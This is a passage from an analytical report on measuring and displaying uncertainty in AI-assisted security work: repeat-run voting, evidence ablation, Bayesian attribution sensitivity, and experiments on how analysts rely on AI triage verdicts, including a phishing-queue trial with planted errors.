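|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.72 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 |

Entropy does not rise evenly with disagreement between runs. One differing result in ten brings it almost to half its maximum, while going from a 7–3 split to 5–5 adds only 0.12 bits. Most analysts would find "malicious in 9 of 10 runs" easier to interpret than "0.47 bits".

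MAGMA returns "uncertain" if the entropy is 0.80 or more. Otherwise, it returns "malicious" for an evidence strength above 0.60, "benign" for one below 0.40, and "uncertain" for anything in between. Five votes can only produce an entropy of 0, 0.72 or 0.97, so a 3–2 split always returns "uncertain", while the result of a 4–1 or unanimous vote depends on the evidence strength.

The rule can label unfamiliar malware "benign", because evidence strength falls when the retrieved examples are a poor match and MAGMA treats low strength as "benign". If nothing in the database resembled a program, its evidence strength could be zero, and MAGMA would label it "benign" even if all five copies had voted "malicious". "Uncertain" would be a safer answer. The problem did not arise in Karbab's test, where every retrieved example was a fairly close match.

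### What rejecting split votes achieved

Karbab reports error rates for three settings of the entropy threshold.

| Files rejected as uncertain | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 4.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 14.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The first row is the closest to a system without rejection. With 10,000 files, half of them malicious (about the mix that the published precision and recall imply), going from the first row to the second would send 370 more files to analysts and prevent 205 errors, so more than half of the extra reviews would prevent an error. Going from the second to the third would add 1,060 reviews and prevent 120 errors, or about one for every nine reviews.

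In this test, the votes were more divided, on average, when the majority was wrong. Average entropy was 0.82 to 0.86 in those cases and 0.12 to 0.14 when the majority was right. If each score came from one set of five votes, at least four in five of the right verdicts were unanimous, compared with at most one in six of the wrong ones.

Karbab also credits rejection with raising accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and cutting false alarms by 4.0 points. Those figures equal MAGMA's lead over MalConv, an older detector that reads raw bytes, so they reflect the whole system rather than rejection alone. Retrieval accounts for much of that lead, because the database search alone, with no language model, had an F1 score of 95.8%. Adding one copy of the model raised the score to 96.4%, and five copies raised it to 98.4%. Seven or ten copies brought no significant further improvement.

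### Why matching answers are weak evidence

MAGMA's five copies share a model, a prompt and the retrieved examples, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause it in the others. The examples matter most. Without them, the language models' F1 score fell to 79.6%, so a bad database search could make all five votes unreliable.

Suppose each of the five copies is wrong on 20% of files. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about one file in 3,000. If all their errors came from the same bad examples, all five would be wrong on one file in five. The actual rate is somewhere between these, and an analyst can't tell where from a unanimous vote on one file.

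A few runs can also miss instability. A tool that gives a different answer in one run out of five, on average, will still give five matching answers about a third of the time. Mezzi and colleagues used ten repeats, but even after ten matching answers, a tool could plausibly give a different one in a quarter of future runs.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested voting as a way to triage alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under a staged attack and gave GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert. A majority vote over three runs closed 54.2% of the attack alerts. A simpler method that ran once closed 40.4% and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

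That comparison makes voting look worse than it is, because the two methods also searched the logs differently. The published counts imply that a single run of the search method used in the vote closed about 52% of the attack alerts, so voting made little difference.

Failed searches explain much of the problem. Single runs closed 98.6% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Three runs that all search the wrong place will usually agree that an alert is harmless. A tool should show the number of empty searches next to the vote, so that analysts don't mistake "3 of 3 runs agree" for three successful investigations.

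Differences between methods were more informative. Tsegai and colleagues tried five ways of organising an investigation, all with the same model and logs. The best one escalated 60% of the attack alerts, while together the five escalated 88%. A team could catch those extra alerts by escalating everything that any method flagged, but it would have to run all five methods and would also escalate 143 harmless alerts.

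Asking the model to review its own answer made its decisions less accurate overall. One kind of review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of the changes from the first kind of review, the model had found no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it had.

A more successful design, AIDA, gives one agent's proposed verdict to a second agent that sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. A third agent then decides, or asks for specific missing evidence. AIDA closed 3.1% of the attack alerts by mistake and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But two kinds of web scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the result may not apply to other attacks.

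### A success rate that counts the best of three runs

Some published scores don't show how often runs disagree. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that names the group behind an attack from its techniques, malware, tools and dates. The researchers generated three answers for each of 30 test reports and counted a success if any of the three was right. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 19 reports, or 63%.

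A tool would get the same 63% whether it was right in all three runs for those 19 reports or in only one run for each. The accuracy of a single run would be 63% in the first case and 21% (19/90) in the second. An analyst with three conflicting answers can't pick the right one without already knowing who the attacker was.

Rani and Shukla also report a score of 73% when the system can give two names per answer. Over three runs, it has up to six chances to name the right group. They chose these measures to allow for variable answers and similar groups, but an analyst needs to see how the answers vary. A vendor should publish the accuracy of a single run and how often the runs agree.

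A display could report "APT28 in two runs, APT29 in one", which would show that all three runs at least named a Russian group. In one of its published errors, AURA ranked APT29 first for an attack attributed to APT28.

### Changing details that should not matter

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues sort the failures of 15 general-purpose and security-specialised language models into three types. The shares below are out of all test cases, and one case could have several types of failure.

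| Type of failure | Example | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Linking a flaw to an attack because one bulletin mentions both | 20% | 12% |
| Contradictory sources | Following an old warning that a newer one corrects | 36% | 26% |
| Poor generalisation | Describing a new kind of attack as a familiar one | 34% | 31% |

Four models labelled each failure, then labelled it again after seeing one another's labels. People checked the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers, which were fewer than 1.8% of the total. Agreement in the second round is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the models could have copied one another. The final share of failures given each label was close to that from human labelling, but the shares can match even when individual failures are mislabelled.

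To test the causes, Meng and colleagues edited details that they thought should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry. They kept the evidence of what the attacker did, including techniques and malware behaviour. The check then calculates how often the original answer survives:

consistency = altered versions with the same answer / all altered versions

A new date on a report shouldn't change the answer from "Group K" to "unknown" if the attack evidence is the same. If three of four altered versions of the report still lead to Group K, the consistency is 75%. A score below a chosen threshold flags the answer as unreliable.

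They also combined the answers from the altered versions into a final answer, giving less weight to versions where the model was unsure. This improved the scores of all 15 models on all 28 tasks. The table shows six of the models' F1 scores on one of these tasks, deciding whether a clue was a false flag.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 | 0.75 |
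| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Lily Cybersecurity 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Combining several answers can help even if the edits do nothing, so the gains don't establish Meng and colleagues' conclusion that spurious correlation was the main obstacle to spotting false flags. A fair comparison would combine the same number of answers to the unedited case.

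A second set of interventions is more informative about causes. One improved the selection of sources, for example by preferring recent ones. The other changed the reasoning instructions, for example by telling the model to lower its confidence if a different date or industry would change its conclusion.

| Failure in general models | Before | Better sources | Better instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
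| Outdated evidence conflicts with recent evidence | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Irrelevant shared feature treated as a cause | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Attack pattern unlike earlier ones | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Better sources helped most with outdated evidence, and better instructions helped most with irrelevant features. This would be expected if failures with outdated evidence come from the source material and failures with irrelevant features come from the reasoning. Of the three kinds of failure, those involving new attack patterns were the hardest to fix.

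Choosing what to edit requires judgement. A victim's industry can be evidence about the attacker, since some groups concentrate on particular targets, and a date can matter if a group stopped using a tool years ago. A changed answer is therefore a reason to look at the edited detail, but it doesn't prove that the model made a mistake.

### Removing part of the logs

An average score can also hide how much an investigation depends on particular evidence. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 11 language models investigate reconstructed attacks, first with all the logs and then with some removed. The models had to report the attacker's actions and cite enough records to prove each one.

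One comparison removed all the evidence except records from individual machines. Among actions provable from either set of logs alone, the share with enough citations fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions that had enough citations in the first reports lacked them in the second. The total barely changed because other actions had enough citations only in the second reports.

In one case, an AI agent with all the logs found the records showing which program had created a suspicious file on a web server. With the network logs removed, it searched a source that was no longer available and never found those records, although they were still in the remaining evidence. Removing the logs changed how the agent investigated as well as what evidence it had.

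Wang and colleagues compared one run under each condition, so some of the 35.5% may be ordinary variation between runs. A sensitivity test needs a repeat-run test as its baseline. If a tool names Group K in nine of ten runs with all the evidence and in seven of ten without the language clues, the difference could easily be chance. A drop to two of ten would be hard to explain by chance.

Another safeguard is to remove an equal amount of irrelevant evidence. Wang and colleagues deleted as many background records as attack records as a control. If both deletions change the answer equally often, the attack records may not be what mattered.

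An answer that doesn't change when evidence is removed can also indicate a problem. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests fact-checking models by removing their evidence in rounds. If the verdict stays the same after the first round, the model may have cited the wrong evidence or hardly used it. If it stays the same after all the evidence is gone, the model is probably answering from what it learned in training. Attribution tools should get the same test. Once the analyst has deleted every clue, the tool should stop naming Group K and report that it doesn't have enough information.

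### Asking which few items matter

Intelligence analysts have a manual version of the sensitivity test. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) as part of a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The table comparing Lazarus with an imitator is a grid of this kind.

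In the sixth of the eight steps in Heuer's method, the analyst identifies the few items of evidence that the conclusion depends on and considers what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. A conclusion that depends on one file name should then look less secure than one supported by several independent pieces of evidence.

Experiments give the method only modest support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for their existing view, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates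 were slightly less accurate.

In the 2018 experiment, accuracy did improve when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these changes cut the average error by 61%. Both experiments tested the method as a whole, so the sixth step may be useful even if the full procedure isn't. It is also the easiest step to automate.

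### An attribution with the clues removed

Suppose a tool is assessing whether Group K carried out an attack. Before looking at the clues, the analyst puts the odds at 1 to 4, or 20%. The tool has four clues with these likelihood ratios:

- code that overlaps with Group K's malware: 10
- servers that Group K has used before: 4
- text in Group K's language inside the malware: 3
- activity during Group K's usual working hours: 1.5

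If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by all four ratios:

odds = 1/4 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 45

Odds of 45 to 1 are a probability of 98%. To remove a clue, the tool leaves out its ratio and calculates again.

| Evidence used | Probability that Group K did it | US likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| All four clues | 98% | Almost certain |
| Without working hours | 97% | Almost certain |
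| Without language strings | 94% | Very likely |
| Without infrastructure | 92% | Very likely |
| Without code overlap | 82% | Very likely |
| Without code overlap and language strings | 60% | Likely |

The attribution looks less secure when the code and language strings are removed together (last row) than when clues are removed one at a time, which never lowers the probability below 82%. Both clues come from the malware file, and an imitator could plant both. A tool should therefore remove clues with a shared origin together, as well as one by one.

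Removing a clue treats it as if nobody had seen it. Proof that another group had planted the clue would weaken the attribution more. Suppose the analyst learned that someone had forged the code overlap and language strings, and judged such a forgery one-fifth as likely if Group K were responsible as if it were not. The odds would fall from 1.5 to 0.3, and the probability from 60% to 23%.

An analyst could read the result in a few lines:

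> Group K almost certainly carried out the attack (98%) if all four clues are genuine and independent. Removing the code overlap lowers the estimate most, to 82%. The language strings come from the same file as the overlapping code, and removing both lowers the estimate to 60%, based on the servers and working hours.

The same calculation can test assumptions. If the ratio for the code overlap were 3 instead of 10, the probability with all four clues would be 93%. If that ratio stayed at 10 but the starting odds were 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 4, the probability would be 65%. The table alone would not show that this attribution depends more on the starting odds than on any single clue.

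### What reruns cost

The arithmetic takes no noticeable time when a tool stores a likelihood ratio for each clue. A language model has no such list, so every row of the table would need new runs, which comes to 60 for six rows at ten runs each. Someone also has to delete every mention of the clue, since a report may describe the same code overlap in its summary, its technical section and a picture caption.

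MAGMA, for example, took about 42 seconds per program on a workstation with six graphics processors, compared with 4.5 seconds for the database search alone. At 42 seconds each, 10,000 files would take nearly five days. Karbab proposes using it only for files that simpler checks can't settle, estimated at 0.1% of daily traffic. If 10,000 files arrived in a day, that would be ten files, which would take seven minutes.

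With 20 clues, there are 20 ways to remove one, 190 ways to remove two and more than a million combinations overall. A team can limit the work by testing groups of clues that share a source or that an outsider could have planted. It can also stop early if the first three runs produce three different attributions, because seven more runs won't make the result usable.

Reruns are easiest to justify before decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as publicly attributing an attack to a government. For routine alerts, searching one more log source may cost less than ten reruns and give the analyst more information.

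### What no rerun can reveal

A rerun can't test whether the evidence is genuine. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes AI investigators that relied on four detectors and became much less accurate when one was corrupted. The investigators' models ran with settings that always produce the same output, so rerunning them on the same evidence would have returned the same wrong answers.

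Checking the detectors' claims against evidence they could not influence recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, errors in that evidence passed into the verdict, so a team that adds such a source has to measure how often it is wrong.

Sensitivity tests have a related limit, because they can only remove evidence that the tool has. In the example, deleting evidence would not reveal that a missing server log pointed to Group L. If the tool had no information about Group L, rerunning the assessment would not add the group as a candidate. Reruns also can't show whether the 98% figure is well calibrated.

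The most useful next step in checking the attribution to Group K is therefore outside the tool, such as asking the hosting company who rented the servers in the week of the attack. If someone other than Group K had taken them over by then, the infrastructure clue would no longer support the attribution, and the estimate without the two clues from the malware file would fall from 60% to 27%.

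## How analysts respond to AI verdicts and confidence displays

A warning on a screen is useful only if analysts make better decisions because of it. The main danger is over-reliance, which means analysts accept a wrong answer from a tool that they would have rejected on their own. To measure it, researchers must know which answers are wrong and compare analysts who saw them with analysts who didn't. Microsoft has run such an experiment with professional analysts. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, small studies and people outside security.

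### Planted mistakes in a phishing queue

Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and analysts have to find the few real phishing attempts among them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that Microsoft, Bono's employer, sells for this work. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

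- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, and could read the agent's verdict and a short written reason for every email.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails sorted in the same way but didn't know that an AI agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and substituting reasons written for other emails. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the agent's reason for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious", so four of the five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of the 20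 "not malicious" verdicts were right. Bono told the aware group these accuracy rates, 80% and 95%.

The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 18% | 12% |
| Wrongly flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Correctly cleared | 35% | 14% |
| Wrongly cleared | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences for cleared emails were statistically significant. The agent's verdict more than halved analysts' errors when it was right to clear an email, but when it was wrong, analysts missed the attack nearly three times as often as the control group. In an average queue, the aware group raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more attacks among the cleared emails. The verdicts therefore did more good than harm on those emails unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false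 alarm.

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. The aware group did spend about 50% longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The published table gives these times in seconds, but only minutes would make sense for this task.) But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the true effect of a wrong flag could plausibly be anything from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The trial found no clear over-reliance on false alarms, but it was too small to rule it out.

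### Why the trial did not test warnings

The aware group knew the agent's overall accuracy but got no warning about the doubtful email. The verdict on that email looked like the other 19 "not malicious" verdicts, and the 95% figure applied equally to all of them, so an analyst who knew that one in 20 such verdicts is wrong still couldn't tell which one to check.

The written reason probably made the mistake harder to notice, since Bono made sure it didn't obviously conflict with the email. The agent's real mistakes might come with weaker reasons. In one real example, the agent cleared a marketing newsletter but noted that the sender had never written before and that nothing was known about its domain's reputation. These doubts came in the middle of a paragraph that concluded the email was harmless. A warning could open with them, as in "Unknown sender, no reputation data".

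The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference. The aware group found most of the malicious emails at the start, and may have paid less attention to the rest for that reason alone. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the two effects, but Bono's table of errors covers only the other two groups.

A test of warnings would need another group that saw the same verdicts, with doubtful ones marked. Some correct verdicts would also need to be marked, since real warnings are often false. The researchers could then count how many more mistakes analysts caught and how much time they lost on needless checks. They could also test having the agent give no verdict on doubtful emails. Analysts would then judge those emails on their own, like the control group, which missed only 17% of the emails that the agent had supposedly cleared.

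### Whether to hide the emails an agent clears

Bono measured productivity as malicious emails found per minute of analyst time. The calculation assumes that analysts using the agent read only the flagged emails, because Microsoft's product closes the others. The table shows how many times more productive these analysts were than the control group.

| Share of emails that are malicious | Perfect agent | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
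|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain comes from reading fewer emails. When 12% of the emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent has to open more than eight for each malicious one, while a perfect agent would pass along only the malicious ones. Bono attributes 78% to 87% of the gain to this filtering and the rest to the verdicts and reasons. When the aware group read the whole queue, it finished only 11% sooner than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

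The headline figure of 6.5 assumes the agent never makes a mistake. An agent that catches 11 out of 11 malicious emails could plausibly miss almost a quarter of malicious emails in the long run. Bono chose the 80% figures because they are close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, so 5.0 is a more realistic estimate for a company where 12% of reported emails are malicious.

An AI agent can help analysts find malicious emails faster without helping them find more. With an 80%-accurate agent, analysts who read only flagged emails would find 70% of the malicious ones, compared with 79% for the control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to four points and was not statistically significant. Bono infers that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss, and the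 four-point gap is larger than the three points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

Bono also argues that analysts should not see the cleared emails, because they usually agree with the agent. But analysts caught 54% of the emails that the agent wrongly cleared. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It would clear 882 emails, including 24 malicious ones. The trial's error rates and times give a rough idea of what a team would gain by reading those 882 emails.

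| What happens to the 882 cleared emails | Attacks caught, out of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Read with the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
| Read without the agent's verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

Reading the cleared emails with their verdicts would take about two hours for each attack caught, plus the time spent on 120 false alarms. A team with a long backlog could reasonably hide the cleared emails, and a bank that expects one stolen password to cost millions could just as reasonably read them all.

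Hiding every cleared email has another disadvantage, which the trial couldn't measure. The team would learn about the agent's misses only when an attack succeeded or someone complained. An attacker who found a style of email that the agent clears could also keep using it without any analyst seeing it. Giving analysts a small random sample of cleared emails, with the verdicts hidden, would help with both problems and take far less work than reading everything.

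An AI agent should need stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it to an analyst. Tsegai and colleagues found that the agents in their alert-triage tests did not consistently investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. The researchers' own design, AIDA, requires stronger evidence to close an alert. In a phishing queue, an agent could hide newsletters from senders it can verify and leave emails from unknown domains for an analyst.

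### What a missed attack costs

Whether an analyst should accept a clearance depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an alert is malicious. Closing the alert costs p × (cost of a missed attack) on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Escalating therefore costs less when p is above (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack), which is the threshold Chowdhury and Tanvir use.

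The rule makes the behaviour of Bono's analysts look more reasonable. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so their threshold was about 1/5, or 20%. They also knew that only 5% of cleared emails were malicious. To justify overruling the agent, the evidence in an email had to raise the odds of an attack almost fivefold, from 1:19 to 1:4. In a SOC where a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, evidence that less than doubled the odds would have been enough. The bonus for speed also gave analysts a reason to agree with the agent. A company with higher stakes might therefore see less over-reliance than the trial did, if its analysts know the stakes and have time to act on them.

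Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule in a simulation with UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic that includes attacks. They treated each connection as an alert and used two ordinary classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. Three fixed rules stood in for analysts with different displays:

- With only a label on the screen, the simulated analyst escalated alerts scored at 50% or more.
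- With an uncalibrated score, the simulated analyst escalated at 70% or more.
- With a calibrated score, an uncertainty level and a recommendation, the simulated analyst escalated at 9% or more.

The table counts a false alarm as 1 and a missed attack as 10.

| Classifier and display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
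| Logistic regression, uncalibrated score | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, proposed display | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, uncalibrated score | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, proposed display | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The large reduction in missed attacks doesn't show that a better display helps people, because no analyst took part and the simulated analysts always followed their rule. The 70% rule was also an assumption about how people react to uncalibrated scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that such scores lead to many more missed attacks, but that happened with only one of the two classifiers. With the other, a random forest, misses barely rose and the total cost fell slightly.

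The proposed display combined calibration with a much lower threshold of 9%, so the simulation can't show how much each contributed. A fairer comparison would also apply that threshold to the uncalibrated scores. The uncertainty level contributed nothing, because its safety rule never changes a decision at that threshold. The rule could change a decision only if a missed attack were treated as less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and Chowdhury and Tanvir tried ratios from 5 to 20.

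The lower threshold also creates work. With the random forest, the simulated analyst escalated about 33,000 more alerts than with the label alone. About 82% of these were attacks, but only because attacks are so common in this dataset. In a real SOC, where nearly all alerts are harmless, most of the extra alerts would be false alarms. The formula also weights every false alarm equally, even if the team has no time left to look at it. A team that can investigate 500 alerts a day but has 900 above the threshold still has to decide which ones to skip.

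Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 25 graduate students and 15 security practitioners but have not run it. Each participant would judge the same alerts with all three displays. If the proposed display did best, the study wouldn't show why, because that display adds a recommendation as well as the calibrated score and the uncertainty level. A fourth display with only the score and uncertainty level would show whether people can use them without a recommendation.

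### Scores, reasons and "what if" explanations

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did test displays on people. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with four alerts for each of four displays:

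- a confidence bar
- a written reason of two or three sentences
- a "what if" explanation, such as a statement that the alert would have a lower priority if the address weren't on a list of known threats
- a confidence bar with a written reason that the participant could open

| | Confidence bar | Written reason | "What if" | Bar and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
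| Average time | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust in the tool (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The confidence bar alone did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Participants found the "what if" display, which works like a small sensitivity test, the most demanding. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the bar and reason together.

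These results are promising but provide little evidence about over-reliance. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, or how participants did in those cases. If the tool is usually right, a display that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy. The "trust calibration" measure comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the tool, so it doesn't show whether they trusted it at the right times. The study also had no group without an explanation, and each display's accuracy is based on only 96 decisions.

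Rajhans recommends messages about the tool's blind spots, such as "Training data did not include this device type." Analysts need this kind of warning when a technique or file is new, but the study didn't test such messages.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which one group received explanations that named sources of uncertainty. Some of these participants said they used the explanations to "judge when to trust the system less". Across the study, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, while people who used its explanations tended to report more. These are correlations, so people who already trusted the AI may have read its explanations more. The correlations are still a good reason to make the evidence easy to access.

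Asking analysts what they want can't show which display works best. The analysts in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) strongly preferred context and reasons to a bare result, and the British officials in the CETaS exercise similarly wanted findings that people could interpret. But the aware group in Bono's study had a reason for every verdict and still missed nearly half of the wrongly cleared emails.

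Another approach is to give analysts evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects which facts about a network alert to show and lists the evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people without SOC experience classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster when they saw only the selected facts than when they saw all of them. Because the study compared fewer facts with more facts, the gain may come from having less to read, and it doesn't show that people do better without a verdict. The study also doesn't show what happens when the assistant omits a crucial fact.

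### Wording and colours

The wording of a recommendation can change how persuasive it is. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when explaining why they agreed. Frequent high-confidence recommendations also led people to accept the tool's output sooner. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation early tended to keep checking and overruling the tool, even after it had improved.

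Malamas and Koutras don't report how many people took part or how large any of the effects were, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison between people who did and didn't meet an early mistake. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular design, though its finding about assertive wording is plausible. A language model can write "this is clearly benign" as easily as "this appears benign", whatever the evidence. A vendor could prevent this by using a fixed rule to choose the wording based on tested scores, although readers would still interpret probability words in different ways.

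Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, tested displays that changed from case to case. Their 104 participants, about half of them students, played customer service workers at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, they chose one of eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. Participants knew that the top reply was right 80% of the time. In the two cases where it was wrong, the right reply came second and the top reply had a low score or a yellow light.

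| | Top reply (wrong) | Second reply (right) | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 6 | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |
| Email 9 | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |

The numbers worked better for email 6 and the lights for email 9. In email 6, the red light may have put people off the right reply. In email 9, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, so people may have compared them properly, whereas with numbers the wrong reply still had the higher score. If that explanation is right, a tool should make it obvious when two answers are close, for instance by listing two possible ATT&CK techniques together instead of ranking them.

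Two emails are too few to be sure. The groups also differed on email 4, where 96% were right with scores and 80% with lights, although the AI's top reply was correct. Markus and colleagues can't explain that difference, and its cause may also have affected the other two emails. Every participant saw an uncertainty display, so the experiment doesn't show whether either display was better than none.

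### Showing two kinds of uncertainty

Some designers want to display aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested this in two experiments with 80 people each. The participants were members of the public in the United States, not security analysts, and their task was to estimate house prices. Each person made an estimate, saw a price range from a simulated AI system, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured reliance as the weight given to the advice:

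weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and changes the guess to $280,000, the weight is 0.8, because the guess moved $80,000 of the $100,000 towards the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate here is the middle of its range.

In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the AI's uncertainty came from the data (aleatoric) and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge (epistemic). People relied less on wider ranges, but the stated source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. As ranges widened, reliance seemed to fall faster among participants who learned of gaps in the AI's knowledge, though this could have been chance.

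In the second experiment, one group saw only the price range, and the other also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was almost the same, at 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The two kinds of uncertainty again had similar effects.

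One difference did appear in a follow-up analysis. People rejected the advice outright more often when the display showed high aleatoric uncertainty as a separate rating than when it showed only a range. The result for epistemic uncertainty was similar but just short of statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues suggest that separate ratings encourage more critical thinking, but they didn't measure whether people were right to reject the advice, so the ratings may also have led people to reject good estimates.

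Their results also point to a problem with vague advice. A wider range is more likely to include a person's first guess, and people whose guess was inside the range changed it less. An analyst who already suspects Group K might react the same way to a tool that lists five possible groups, including Group K. The list hardly supports that suspicion, but the analyst may take it as confirmation.

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, got a different result with 240 participants who predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing none, but aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more. The larger sample may have revealed an effect that Holstein and colleagues missed, or the difference may be due to the task. The two studies give designers no dependable rule about which kind of uncertainty people take more seriously.

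Neither result shows whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps an analyst decide what to do next. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' study could only change their estimates. A more useful experiment would measure whether analysts who see "the mail server's logs are missing" request those logs more often, and whether they waste less time collecting more of the same data when it wouldn't help. Plain descriptions like this would also be easier to understand than the technical terms. Holstein and colleagues replaced those terms with "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty", and still had to give participants a tutorial and a comprehension test.

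### Reliance in working SOCs

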